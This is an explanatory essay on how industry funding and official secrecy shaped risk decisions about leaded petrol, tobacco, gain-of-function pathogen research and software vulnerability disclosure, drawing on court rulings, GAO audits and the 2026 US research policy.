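In September 1965 Patterson argued in the *Archives of Environmental Health* that the average American was "being subjected to severe chronic lead insult". According to Caltech, most experts then believed that nature and industry contributed roughly equal amounts of the lead people took in, and that the total was safe. Patterson compared modern Americans with their preindustrial ancestors instead of with one another, and estimated that they carried as much as a hundred times more lead. If he was right, the people Kehoe had treated as unexposed had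 been exposed too. Patterson had shown that the lead was unnatural, but it would take further evidence to show that it was injuring ordinary people.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *50 years ago Building the case against lead* reports that some readers found Patterson's argument prophetic and others found it absurd. Kehoe reviewed the paper and advised the journal to print it, but only because he expected others to refute it. Patterson's supporters later reported that he lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and that members of Caltech's board pressed the university to dismiss him. Caltech kept him, but in 1971 the National Research Council left him off a panel on lead in the air, although few people knew more about measuring it. It is hard to prove that the lead industry caused each of these setbacks, since a geochemist who told doctors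 that they had misunderstood a poison would have made enemies anyway.

### The evidence that ended leaded petrol

In February 1972 the new US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed reducing lead in petrol to protect public health. It read the law as allowing prudent measures without irrefutable evidence of harm, which reversed Kehoe's rule. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, the official in charge had trouble finding scientists who would support the proposal publicly, and the one who came forward early on had few published studies for support. This was unsurprising, since one industry had dominated the research for nearly fifty years. The EPA's case rested largely on evidence that lead interfered with the body's production of haem, the part of blood that carries oxygen, at levels below those that caused obvious illness.

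Ethyl sued, but in 1976 a federal appeals court narrowly upheld the regulation and accepted that the EPA could act on a significant risk before anyone proved actual harm. Carmakers had meanwhile begun to fit catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases but are ruined by lead, so new cars needed unleaded petrol regardless of lead's effects on health. The health evidence was therefore not the only reason for the first cuts in lead.

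Stronger evidence came after the cuts had started. In 1979 the paediatrician Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their milk teeth scored lower on intelligence tests, even when they had never shown signs of poisoning. PBS's *The Man Who Warned the World About Lead* explains that researchers had previously thought of lead poisoning as brief and treatable. A national health survey then found that Americans' average blood lead had fallen by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, as sales of leaded petrol declined. This was the large comparison that the 1926 committee had wanted, except that it covered a period when leaded petrol use was falling rather than rising.

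The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a systematic review from 2022, reports that no level of lead is safe and attributes millions of premature deaths to leaded petrol. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, observed that it took two years to put lead into petrol and about sixty to get it out. In a speech in April 1925, quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, Henderson predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public and the government noticed.

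### The cigarette makers' "Frank Statement"

In mid-December 1953 the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Recent studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and scientists had produced tumours in mice by painting them with cigarette tar. According to PBS's *A Council of War*, all but one of the major cigarette companies took part, and the executives feared for their industry's survival. They turned to the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, which called the situation "a serious problem of public relations" in a memo that month.

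On 4 January 1954, tobacco companies published a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers, aimed at about 43 million people (*Jan. 4, 1954*). The companies argued that the experiments on mice were inconclusive, that lung cancer had many possible causes, and that there was no proof that smoking was one of them. They also said they believed their products were not injurious to health. They promised to support research into tobacco and health, form a joint committee, and put "a scientist of unimpeachable integrity" in charge of its research (Tobacco Industry Research Committee, 1954).

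The evidence that smoking caused lung cancer was already stronger than the advertisement suggested. In November 1953, a British expert panel had concluded in an unpublished report that the association between smoking and lung cancer was firmly established and that there was a strong presumption that smoking was the cause. A reader in 1954 might still have found the advertisement reasonable, because lung cancer takes decades to develop, nobody could run an experiment on people, and some eminent statisticians doubted the link.

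The committee was less independent than it sounded. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, Hill & Knowlton ran it for the industry from offices one floor below the firm's own in the Empire State Building. The companies appointed Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist who had once led the organisation that became the American Cancer Society, as scientific director. He and his scientific advisers gave grants to university researchers, many of them very good, mostly for basic work on subjects such as heredity, cell biology and the general causes of cancer. Much of this was useful science, but little of it tested whether cigarettes cause disease. The committee became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964 and lasted until the late 1990s. It spent hundreds of millions of dollars over more than four decades, and throughout that time its spokesmen could truthfully say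 that research was continuing.

Tobacco money shaped the science differently from Ethyl's. Ethyl funded Kehoe's laboratory, which supplied most of what anyone knew about lead in ordinary people. The tobacco companies had no such control, because governments and universities kept publishing evidence against cigarettes, so they paid for enough other research to make the harm from smoking look like an open question.

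### What the companies knew

Lawsuits later forced the companies to hand over millions of pages of internal documents. In February 1953, ten months before the Plaza meeting, Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed the published research for the company and wrote that clinical studies tended to confirm a relationship between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 three British tobacco scientists toured American laboratories, including company laboratories and some that the committee supported, and reported that nearly everyone they met believed that smoking caused lung cancer. In 1969 an executive at Brown & Williamson explained the purpose of the public argument, writing that "doubt is our product".

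The US government sued the main tobacco companies in 1999 under a law written to fight organised crime. After a trial of about nine months, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006, in *United States v. Philip Morris*, that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public. She found that they had known for fifty years or more that smoking caused disease, had denied it, and had hidden or destroyed research. She also found that they had misled people about addiction, "light" cigarettes and the danger to non-smokers. In her account, the research committee and its successor claimed to be independent but served the companies' public relations and legal defence, and lawyers chose some of the funded projects.

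Kessler had heard both sides and seen the documents, so her findings carry more weight than a historian's reading of a few memos. An appeals court upheld the main ruling in 2009. An earlier appeal decision had barred her from making the companies give up past profits. Her main remedy was to order them to publish corrections, which began to appear in American newspapers in 2017.

In *Failed promises of the cigarette industry and its effect on consumer misperceptions*, Cummings, Morley and Hyland (2002) compared the industry's 1954 pledges with what the companies said and did afterwards, and found that the industry had not kept them.

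### Whether Kehoe believed his own argument

Kehoe may well have been sincere. He told the conference exactly how he had spoiled his guinea pig experiment, and called his data on people suggestive but not conclusive. He said industrial progress was not the same as human progress. He had also seen deaths fall at plants that followed his safety rules, which may have encouraged him to think lead could be managed everywhere. None of the evidence discussed here shows that he privately believed exhaust was poisoning the public.

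His employers are harder to excuse. They insisted on approving government papers, and Ethyl paid a consultant whom others took for an independent expert. A 1927 magazine advertisement for Ethyl petrol praised its power without mentioning lead. But the company had taken the fuel off the market before anyone could force it to, which the cigarette makers never did.

Kehoe therefore seems to have foreseen that his rule would protect his sponsors, and accepted this. An official who sincerely believes that a matter belongs with his own agency may do the same. The tobacco companies intended to protect themselves, and wrote down what they were doing. But smokers and motorists heard much the same argument, that the evidence was incomplete and research was under way, and they could not see the documents that distinguish the two cases. A sincere expert can do as much damage as a dishonest one, and may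 be more persuasive.

### What honest caution would have looked like

Some health alarms are false. Kehoe told the conference about a filling-station worker whose dentist had blamed leaded petrol for trouble in his mouth. The man turned out to have an ordinary gum infection that cleared up within days. Later scares have done serious harm. In 1998 a British doctor suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might cause autism. The claim was false, but some parents stopped vaccinating their children, and measles returned. Asking for better evidence before frightening people may therefore protect them.

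The 1925 resolution came close to being a fair way to make such a request. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour group, had persuaded the delegates to add that the study should use only public money and that its results should go to a public conference with labour represented. The table compares the resolution with the two arrangements industry preferred.

| | The 1925 resolution | Kehoe's rule | The cigarette makers' committee |
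|---|---|---|---|
| What would settle the matter | An expert statement on the hazard, with no threshold set in advance | Proof of "an actual hazard", never defined | Nothing specified |
| Deadline | 1 January 1926, if possible | None | None |
| Who paid for research | The public | The lead industry | The tobacco industry |
| Sales in the meantime | Suspended | Continued | Continued |

The resolution did not specify what findings would count against the fuel. If everyone had agreed beforehand that any measurable build-up of lead in drivers or garage workers would do so, the slight build-up that the committee observed might have kept the fuel off the market. Ethyl could have argued for a more lenient test, but it would have had to do so before seeing the results.

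A second deadline should also have followed the first. Seven months was too short to study a slow poison, and a longer study would have meant a longer ban or more exposure. The committee could have allowed sales for, say, three years, with permission lapsing unless a publicly funded study supported renewal. Ethyl would then have had a reason to want the research finished.

Governments can warn the public while they wait for evidence. In 1977, after saccharin, an artificial sweetener, caused bladder tumours in rats, the US Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban it. Congress blocked the ban for eighteen months, ordered further studies, and required a label warning that saccharin had caused cancer in laboratory animals. Congress repeatedly extended the delay beyond the planned eighteen months, but in the meantime shoppers could read the warning and decide for themselves. The alarm turned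 out to be mistaken, because the tumours arose in a way that did not apply to people, and Congress removed the label in 2000.

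## Reviewing risks in confidence: dangerous pathogen research

Experts argued about the harms of leaded petrol and cigarettes while both were on sale. Arguments about dangerous pathogen research usually come earlier, before an experiment is funded or its results are published. The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference kept biological weapons off the agenda, but by 2011 deliberate misuse was the main worry.

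### Two papers on bird flu

In the autumn of 2011, *Science* and *Nature* were each considering a paper on H5N1, a bird flu virus. Over half of the few people known to have caught it had died, but it did not spread from person to person. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin, had altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. NIH said it had funded both studies. Fouchier had already told a conference that his result was "very bad news", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, so reporters were writing about the virus before either paper appeared.

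US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on legitimate research that could be misused, what the journals should do. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out that the board had no legal power over either paper. In December its members voted unanimously that the journals should leave out the information others would need to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, they thought the possible benefits for vaccines and for monitoring birds did not justify the risk of misuse.

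The board's chair said the board did not want to keep the details from people with a legitimate need to know them, or to let the United States dominate a global issue. That meant someone had to decide who had a legitimate need. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva led to a letter from 22 scientists and health officials in 11 countries, who called for full publication. Ken Berns, a member of the board, told *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international way to pass on the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on". This counts against the suspicion that officials wanted to control access, since they turned down the chance to do so.

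Both authors revised their papers and supplied more data, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after further revision. CTV News reported that the majority did not think anyone could misuse the information in the near term, and that the board's report had a section for the six dissenters' views. Both papers came out that year.

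It is unclear how much the new data changed the board's mind and how much it gave up because nobody could make redaction work. Outsiders could at least ask, because the board had published its advice, votes and disagreements. It had asked for secrecy about the experiments but was fairly open about its own decision. When the government later began reviewing such research before funding it, officials did almost the opposite.

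### The pause and the P3CO review

The altered viruses already existed when the board saw the two papers. A review before funding could prevent a risky experiment as well as limit what people learned from it.

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding gain-of-function research that it expected to increase the transmissibility or harmfulness of influenza viruses or of the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) identified 21 affected projects, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Accidents in government laboratories that summer had added to concern about this research. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had mistakenly sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, and researchers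 had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government cold room. Neither accident involved gain-of-function research, but both showed that well-equipped laboratories could be careless with dangerous material.

In 2016 the NSABB recommended an extra review for the small part of this research that could create a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent. It also wanted an advisory body designed for openness and public engagement to help evaluate the government's policies. In December 2017 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the NIH's parent department, ended the pause and introduced the P3CO review, named after the phrase "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight". It worked as follows:

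1. A researcher applied to an agency such as the NIH, and other scientists judged the proposal's merit.
2. The agency's own staff decided whether the work was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. At the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of the NIH that funds most of this research, the officer handling the grant looked first and an institute committee looked second.
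3. If they thought it was, the agency could refer the proposal to a review group within HHS, with an analysis of risks and benefits and a safety plan. The researcher could instead remove or change the risky part.
4. The group applied eight criteria. Among other things, it asked whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method would answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could respond quickly to an accident.
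5. The group advised the agency, which made the final decision, could attach safety conditions to the money, and told the White House science office what it had decided.

The review did not cover privately funded research, work to monitor diseases and produce vaccines, or natural pathogens, however dangerous. The group could consider an experiment only if the agency that wanted to fund it sent it for review, and the agency did not have to take the group's advice. HHS officials told the GAO that the National Security Council had determined that only a funding agency could award money or attach conditions.

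### The four projects

The group reviewed four projects, all from NIAID, and HHS briefly describes each on its website. Two were flu projects that the 2014 pause had interrupted. NIAID referred them in 2018, and the group accepted them with changes meant to increase the benefits and reduce the risks. It found no safer method that would work as well. NIAID released the money in 2019 and wrote the changes into the terms of the grants.

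NIAID funded only the parts of a third project, referred in 2019, that did not involve enhanced pathogens. The fourth, referred in 2024, consisted mainly of enhanced pathogen work, and NIAID funded none of it. So the review changed three projects and was followed by the refusal of one, which is good evidence that it was more than a formality. HHS did not fund the fourth proposal and so has not published it.

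Official accounts of the third project differ. In 2023 the GAO reported that the group had found it acceptable with extra safety measures, and that the NIH funded it after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve enhanced pathogens. HHS says the group found the enhanced pathogen part "not acceptable" as proposed. Both may be describing the same advice, since a proposal that needs extra measures is not acceptable as it stands. But the GAO's account implies that the researchers or the NIH went further than the group required, while HHS's account implies that the group rejected that part of the work. Outsiders could settle the matter if HHS published the group's recommendation.

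The number four is also hard to interpret. The NIH told the GAO that it supported roughly 200 to 300 projects a year involving the most dangerous listed pathogens and toxins, but most of these would not have met the definition of an enhanced pandemic pathogen. Some researchers may have dropped a risky experiment when NIAID staff raised a concern, in which case the review did more good than the number suggests. Staff may also have read the definition too narrowly and let risky projects through. The public figures are not detailed enough to show whether one or both of these happened.

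A disputed example is the NIH's grant to EcoHealth Alliance for research on bat coronaviruses. NIH officials did not refer it to the review group, because nobody had shown that the viruses infected people and they did not expect the experiments to make the viruses more dangerous to humans. The NIH later flagged the work as a risk and added a condition under which the researchers would have to stop. The officials may have applied the definition correctly, but they were judging their own grant, and the review group could not ask to review it.

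### Secret experiments and secret decisions

HHS did not name the members of the review group. The group's chair told GAO auditors that confidentiality protected members' privacy and the integrity of the process. HHS officials told them that staff had received threats to their safety because people believed they were involved in gain-of-function research. The officials also did not want to reveal researchers' unpublished ideas, and the NIH argued that reviewers criticise proposals more frankly in private.

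The threats were a serious reason to withhold members' names, particularly once the origin of COVID-19 had become a bitter political argument. But HHS also did not publish members' qualifications or explain how they applied the eight criteria. The chair told the auditors that the members were HHS officials with suitable expertise, which shows that HHS could describe the group in general terms without exposing anyone.

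Thomas Inglesby, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, were among the main critics. They objected that HHS had approved the first experiments without telling the public, although White House guidance from 2017 called for as much openness as possible about funded projects. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (Inglesby and Lipsitch, 2020) recommended that HHS publish the reviewers' names, its assessment of risks and benefits, and any dissenting views before releasing money. It also recommended that most reviewers come from outside the funding agency and its sister agencies.

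Inglesby and Lipsitch accepted that the NIH keeps ordinary grant reviews private, since choosing the wrong cancer study mainly leaves a better one unfunded. But they thought the public had a stronger claim to see the reasoning behind reviews of enhanced flu virus research, because a misjudgment there could kill people who had never heard of the grant.

Inglesby and Lipsitch wanted more openness about decisions but also more caution about dangerous material. They would have let HHS leave out experimental details that could help rivals catch up with the researchers. They wanted security experts to review papers before publication. They also wanted a presumption against sharing the enhanced viruses, although scientists are normally expected to share their materials.

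Secrecy about an experiment can keep a dangerous method from someone who would use it, but secrecy about a decision rarely makes a virus harder to copy. While it may protect reviewers from threats, it also protects the agency from criticism. As the Chicago and Oak Ridge scientists feared in 1945, an agency can cite the danger of the subject when it is withholding only its own judgement.

The two kinds of secrecy overlap in one place, HHS's reasons for refusing the 2024 proposal, because explaining them in detail might show other people which experiment looked most dangerous. Norris Bradbury had raised the same problem over the Philadelphia physicists' book. HHS could have avoided it by giving its reasons in general terms. Publishing how many proposals staff had screened, what expertise the reviewers had, or whether they had all agreed posed no such problem.

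### The GAO's two audits

Members of Congress had been pressing for more information. In 2021 Senator Charles Grassley obtained a description of the referral process from the NIH's director. The GAO then examined the review between September 2021 and January 2023. Its auditors read the rules and the files of the two funded flu projects, questioned officials, and interviewed nine experts and an organisation of biosafety officers. They assessed the review against five criteria that the GAO had developed for fields where accidents are unlikely but could have far-reaching effects, such as nuclear safety. The criteria are the power to carry out reviews, openness, expertise, independence and enforcement.

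The review fell short on the first two. HHS had not defined "reasonably anticipated", so one official might refer an experiment that would probably produce an enhanced pathogen, while another might refer only one that was certain to. HHS and CDC officials agreed that more clarity would help. NIH officials thought the rules were clear enough, although NIAID had written its own guidance telling staff to refer doubtful cases.

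HHS disclosed so little about the group's members that even Congress's own auditors could not judge whether they had the necessary expertise. This is more troubling than keeping the members' names from the public. The result on enforcement was better, since the conditions NIAID attached to the two flu grants matched the group's recommendations, even though its advice was not binding.

GAO asked HHS to define the phrase and to publish non-sensitive information about the group and its methods. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with these two recommendations. It accepted a third, about the rules for handling newly emerged pathogens during an emergency, and GAO has since marked it as implemented.

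At the request of members of the House of Representatives, GAO conducted a second audit from January 2024 to January 2026 and published the results in *High Risk Research* (2026). The auditors reviewed literature published mainly between 2019 and 2024, interviewed eight experts, and studied how four HHS agencies assess pathogen research. The experts split evenly on whether gain-of-function research of concern had helped to produce vaccines and treatments, and seven thought it could pose safety and security risks. None of the publications identified an illness or outbreak that had definitely come from such research, though one raised the possibility that COVID-19 had. One expert was convinced that it had, and another thought a laboratory accident was one possible explanation among others.

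The auditors found that the agencies' procedures were generally consistent with official biosafety guidance. This is some reassurance that the confidentiality was not hiding a careless process, although the auditors did not reassess each decision. They also found that the agencies already reported much of the missing information to other officials. In December 2024, for example, the agencies told the president's homeland security adviser, but not the public, what risks they had found in a wider class of research that could be misused and what safety measures applied to it.

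The US Food and Drug Administration said it did not publish such information because nobody required it to. Some of the people running the system did not think this secrecy was necessary. Officials at the CDC and at the HHS office that coordinated the P3CO review told the auditors they would support releasing general information, such as how many proposals their agencies had turned down because of the risk.

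The GAO recommended that HHS regularly publish the outcomes of its risk reviews, the safety measures and the number of higher-risk projects. HHS again neither agreed nor disagreed, but promised openness once a new policy was in place. As of December 2025 it had still not carried out the two 2023 recommendations about the P3CO review. Nor had the government acted on a 2009 recommendation to make one body responsible for evaluating high-containment laboratories across the country, including private ones. However, the GAO also reported that HHS and other departments had carried out 49 of the 58 recommendations it had made on pathogen research over the previous decade.

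### Who gained from the confidentiality

Confidentiality gave reviewers some protection from people who might threaten them. It also let researchers keep their ideas from competitors and avoid a public argument over each grant, but they had to design projects without knowing how the group applied its criteria.

The funding agencies probably gained most. NIAID could screen its own proposals, take advice from colleagues in the same department, and make the final decision without defending it in public. Private reviews are normal at the NIH, and many officials may have seen no reason to treat these differently. The evidence here does not show that they wanted confidentiality to protect their grants. But by 2020 critics had explained the problem in print, and by January 2023 the GAO had proposed a remedy that did not require naming anyone. After that, HHS knew that it was withholding more than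 the threats could justify, so it at least foresaw the advantage to its agencies.

The secrecy also hurt the agencies. When people already suspected the NIH of hiding something about COVID-19, it had little published reasoning to show them. In February 2025 a senator introduced a bill to ban federal research grants to institutions that did certain kinds of gain-of-function research. The next month members of both houses introduced bills to create an independent board that would have to approve funding. Fuller disclosure might not have satisfied these critics, but it would have let moderate ones examine the agencies' reasoning.

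### The July 2026 policy

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new policy on what his order called dangerous gain-of-function research, and the NIH suspended funding for such projects the following month. The resulting *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026, replaces the P3CO guidance. It forbids federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or helping it evade vaccines, if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences".

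Research that might, but does not clearly, meet this definition goes to a single government-wide review body. The lead scientist must first state in writing whether a proposal falls into either category. A statement that it does not is called a negative attestation. If the scientist thinks it may, a committee at their institution helps assess it. The government-wide body then has about 90 days to advise the funding agency.

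This partly solves the problem of referral. The P3CO group saw only the proposals that the funder sent it, but the new body may audit up to 25 per cent of negative attestations each year, chosen at random. Suppose, for illustration, that scientists file 1,000 negative attestations and 12 are wrong. If the body audits 250, it should expect to catch three. If it audits 40, it will more often than not catch none. The policy sets a maximum but no minimum, so the strength of the check depends on how many audits the body chooses to do. Scientists who deliberately file a false attestation can lose federal life sciences research funding for up to five years, which may deter them even if audits are rare.

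The policy also specifies that research has the potential for a dangerous outcome only if experts would generally expect that outcome with more than a trivial likelihood. An experiment that could technically produce the outcome but is very unlikely to do so does not count. HHS had never defined "reasonably anticipated" as clearly.

The body's independence is less certain. Although the policy calls it an independent third party, the funding agencies set it up, and its members can include government officials. Members must have no conflicts of interest, but the policy does not require the majority from outside government that Inglesby and Lipsitch had wanted. The body still only makes recommendations. It must "provide the names" of its members, but the policy does not specify whether to the public or only to other officials.

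The body must publish a yearly report on its recommendations but leave out information that might compromise national security, the safety of research, business secrets, intellectual property or sensitive details about individuals. Each exception has a legitimate use, but officials could cite the one for individuals' details to withhold members' names, and the policy does not direct them to publish as much as they safely can.

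| | P3CO review | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what reviewers see | The funding agency | The scientist, institution and agency, subject to random audits |
| Who the reviewers are | HHS officials, names withheld | Officials and outside experts; no rule on whether the public learns their names |
| What the public learns about decisions | Short summaries of four projects | A yearly report, with exceptions |
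| Dissenting views | Not published | No requirement to publish them |
| Privately funded research | Not covered | Institutions with federal life sciences funding must report it to the government; no ban |

Some critics of the research were pleased with the policy. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, writing for the group Biosafety Now in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed the fact that the ban would cover experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. He also praised the policy for treating uncertain cases separately, since no list can anticipate everything researchers might do.

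Virologists who value the research have grounds to object. According to one report in the GAO's 2026 review, no other method can supply some of the knowledge it produces, and half of the GAO's experts credited it with helping to develop vaccines or treatments. The definition is also broad. One of the seven outcomes is a change in which hosts a pathogen can infect, and an experiment with that outcome is forbidden if its consequences, which can include trade losses or an information hazard, could be serious enough. A scientist who fails to recognise and report forbidden work may lose funding even if the result was unexpected. Cautious researchers may therefore avoid legitimate work near the boundary. Cryptographers in the 1970s faced similar uncertainty when they had to guess which subjects the export rules covered.

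The policy is more careful in other respects. It does not prohibit the development of essential medical products, and agencies can request a faster review in an emergency or for national security. The White House must review the policy at least every four years, although the ban has no end date and no criteria for lifting it.

Officials have yet to write important parts of the rules. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 28 July, mostly restates the policy and confirms that suspended projects will stay suspended until the new arrangements are ready. Agencies must set up the review body by 18 October 2026 and issue guidance to institutions by 17 November, which are 90 and 120 days after 20 July. The body must then write its own charter and criteria, which could determine whether it publishes its members' names, its reasons and its disagreements.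 Outside evaluators of AI systems face similar choices about what to disclose.

The NIH has been more open about local oversight. Since June 2025 it has expected institutions to post the minutes of their biosafety committees, which check laboratory work involving altered genes, and it has published the committees' membership lists. In August 2026 the NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a wider biosafety policy to replace the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. Under the draft, each institution would have to keep a current list of its committee's members on its website, according to a summary by the NIH (2026). Local committee members are probably less likely to attract threats than members of a national body that rules on the most disputed experiments. But the NIH evidently does not think reviewers of dangerous research always need anonymity.

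## Setting the terms of disclosure: software vulnerabilities

Officials who refuse to fund the creation of a dangerous virus may keep it from ever existing. But when a researcher finds a flaw in a web browser or a car's electronic lock, the flaw is already in every copy of the product, and other people may find it too. Software makers have often asked researchers to keep such flaws quiet. They had a good reason, since attackers read what researchers publish, but they also had a financial interest, since repairs cost money and news of a flaw can reduce sales.

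### Whom to tell

A researcher who finds a flaw in somebody else's product can tell the maker, everyone or no one. If she tells only the maker, it has time to release a fix before attackers hear of the problem. This is best for users if the maker acts quickly. Otherwise they keep trusting a product that the maker knows is unsafe, and they get no warning if an attacker has found the same flaw.

If a researcher who finds a flaw tells everyone, users who follow security news can immediately take precautions, such as switching off the faulty feature, and the software's maker has to respond in front of its customers. But attackers hear at the same time, and most users do not follow security news. Silence protects the researcher from lawsuits, but it is harmless to users only if nobody else finds the flaw. Some people who find flaws instead sell what they know to criminals, or to governments that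 want to break into computers, and these buyers want the flaws to stay unfixed.

In his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram* (2001), Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who ran a security company, described the danger from a software flaw as a graph over time. The danger rises as more people learn of the flaw, and jumps when somebody writes an exploit, a program that lets even unskilled people use the flaw. It falls after the maker releases a patch, but never to zero, because many users do not install the patch. Schneier called the area under this curve the window of exposure. Supporters of secrecy hoped to keep the danger low, while supporters of *full disclosure*, the immediate publication of all details, hoped to shorten the time it lasted.

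### Microsoft against "information anarchy"

In the early years, secrecy was normal. CERT (now CERT/CC), a US clearing house for flaw reports founded in 1988, checked each report, told the software's maker, and published the flaw once a fix was ready. According to Schneier, this gave makers no reason to hurry. Some makers threatened researchers, and many flaws stayed open for years. Frustrated researchers began to post full details on public mailing lists, and makers began to patch faster.

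In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (October 2001), Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, attacked the practice of publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting software flaws. By his estimate, five worms, programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer, had recently done billions of dollars of damage. All five used flaws for which somebody had published such instructions, and some copied the published code and file names, which was strong evidence that publication had helped the attackers. Culp added that users did not need the instructions, just as a person can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache.

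He also pointed out that makers had released patches before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before, and that few people had installed them. So publishing instructions had not frightened users into protecting themselves. But the main argument for full disclosure was that publicity made makers write patches faster, and users' failure to install patches does not show whether it did. On that point, Culp only warned that if openness led to attacks, makers would "have no choice but to find other ways to protect their customers".

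Culp asked security professionals for "some self-restraint", and wanted them to be "smart, prudent, and responsible". They were to report a flaw to the maker, work with it until the patch was complete, and then publish which products had the flaw, what damage it could do and how users could protect themselves. Under these terms, a responsible researcher waits as long as the maker takes to finish the patch. Schneier noticed that Culp had not promised to fix flaws promptly in return. According to The Register's *MS 'Security Framework' is another .NET vulnerability* (2001), large companies and security vendors welcomed Culp's essay and nearly everyone else panned it.

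Schneier thought Microsoft's motive was obvious, because suppressing information is easier than repairing products and analysts were already advising customers to abandon its web server software. He had no internal documents to prove this, and he sold security services himself. He admitted that researchers often publish flaws for publicity or to sell something, but argued that a selfish motive does not make the information bad. By the same reasoning, Microsoft's advice could be sound even if its motive was selfish.

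The two men were closer than their rhetoric suggests. Schneier agreed that handing out easy-to-use exploits was irresponsible, and possibly criminal, and he opposed publishing flaws in critical systems that nobody could easily repair. He also wanted researchers to warn the maker first, but to set a publication date a few weeks away and keep to it. In 2010 Microsoft replaced the phrase "responsible disclosure" with "coordinated vulnerability disclosure", which does not imply that researchers who publish without the maker's consent are irresponsible.

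### Cisco and Michael Lynn

In July 2005 Michael Lynn of Internet Security Systems (ISS) was due to tell the Black Hat security conference that an attacker could run code on Cisco's routers, the machines that direct internet traffic. The Register (2005) reported that ISS withdrew the talk under pressure from Cisco, and that the organisers let Cisco's employees rip the talk's ten pages out of the conference proceedings. Lynn resigned from ISS and gave the talk anyway.

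Cisco and ISS sued Lynn and the conference. In its *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (2005), Cisco accused them of "irresponsible public disclosure of illegally obtained proprietary information" and of ignoring the industry's procedures for "responsible disclosure". Lynn's lawyer, Jennifer Granick, who calls herself "clearly partisan", set out the legal claims in *An Insider's View of 'Ciscogate'* (2005). ISS claimed copyright in the slides. Cisco claimed copyright in fragments of its code, and said that what Lynn had learned by taking its software apart was a trade secret. Granick could not believe a court would protect a product's defect as a trade secret, which she compared to letting a carmaker hide that its car blows up when hit from behind.

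No judge ruled on her argument, because the parties settled within 24 hours and Lynn agreed to a permanent injunction against circulating the material further. He had a plausible legal defence but strong reasons not to rely on it, like the Stanford students who stood silent while Hellman presented their cryptography papers in 1977.

Granick said that Cisco had already fixed the flaw. Lynn complained that the company had not done enough to persuade customers to upgrade or to explain why they should. Cisco replied that it generally waited until customers could judge their risk and know how to reduce it. The day after the talk, it promised a security advisory within a day. The timing suggests that the publicity hurried the company, although Cisco said it was clearing up confusion Lynn had caused. Cisco and ISS also said that they had prepared a safer version of the talk and that the conference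 had refused it. Granick never saw this version. She maintained that Lynn had left out the exploit, and that other researchers who saw the talk thought building an exploit from it would take a lot of work.

### Volkswagen's injunction

Volkswagen had a better argument. Roel Verdult and Barış Ege of Radboud University in the Netherlands and Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham had studied the Megamos Crypto chip, which helps stop thieves from starting a car without its key. The USENIX Security conference accepted their paper for August 2013. The IPKat's *Can you Tango with a Megamos?* (2013) reports that Mr Justice Birss of the High Court in London granted a preliminary injunction against publication on 25 June. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Volkswagen and other keyless ignitions easy to hack*, he did so because the paper could help "a sophisticated criminal gang with the right tools"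 to steal cars.

The researchers had warned the chip's manufacturer in 2012, though accounts differ on when Volkswagen heard. But a carmaker cannot repair a chip in millions of keys as easily as a software company can issue a patch. Tim Watson, a security specialist at the University of Warwick, told ConsumerAffairs that the flaw was serious and hard to correct quickly. The flaw was close to the kind that Schneier had thought nobody should publish, though he was thinking of dangers such as an attack on air traffic control.

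The University of Birmingham said it was disappointed that the court "did not uphold the defense of academic freedom and public interest" (Satter, *Volkswagen stops academics from revealing car hack*, 2013). Verdult gave a talk at the 2013 conference but left out the technical core. The full paper appeared in August 2015, after the researchers agreed with Volkswagen to remove one sentence describing part of the chip's calculations, according to The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen Sued Researchers To Hide Key Hacking Flaw* (2015). Volkswagen may have become more willing to compromise over time, but the outcome suggests that a much narrower restriction could have met its concern in 2013. The injunction did not stop thieves from studying the chip, and car owners who might have bought an extra lock had less reason to do so.

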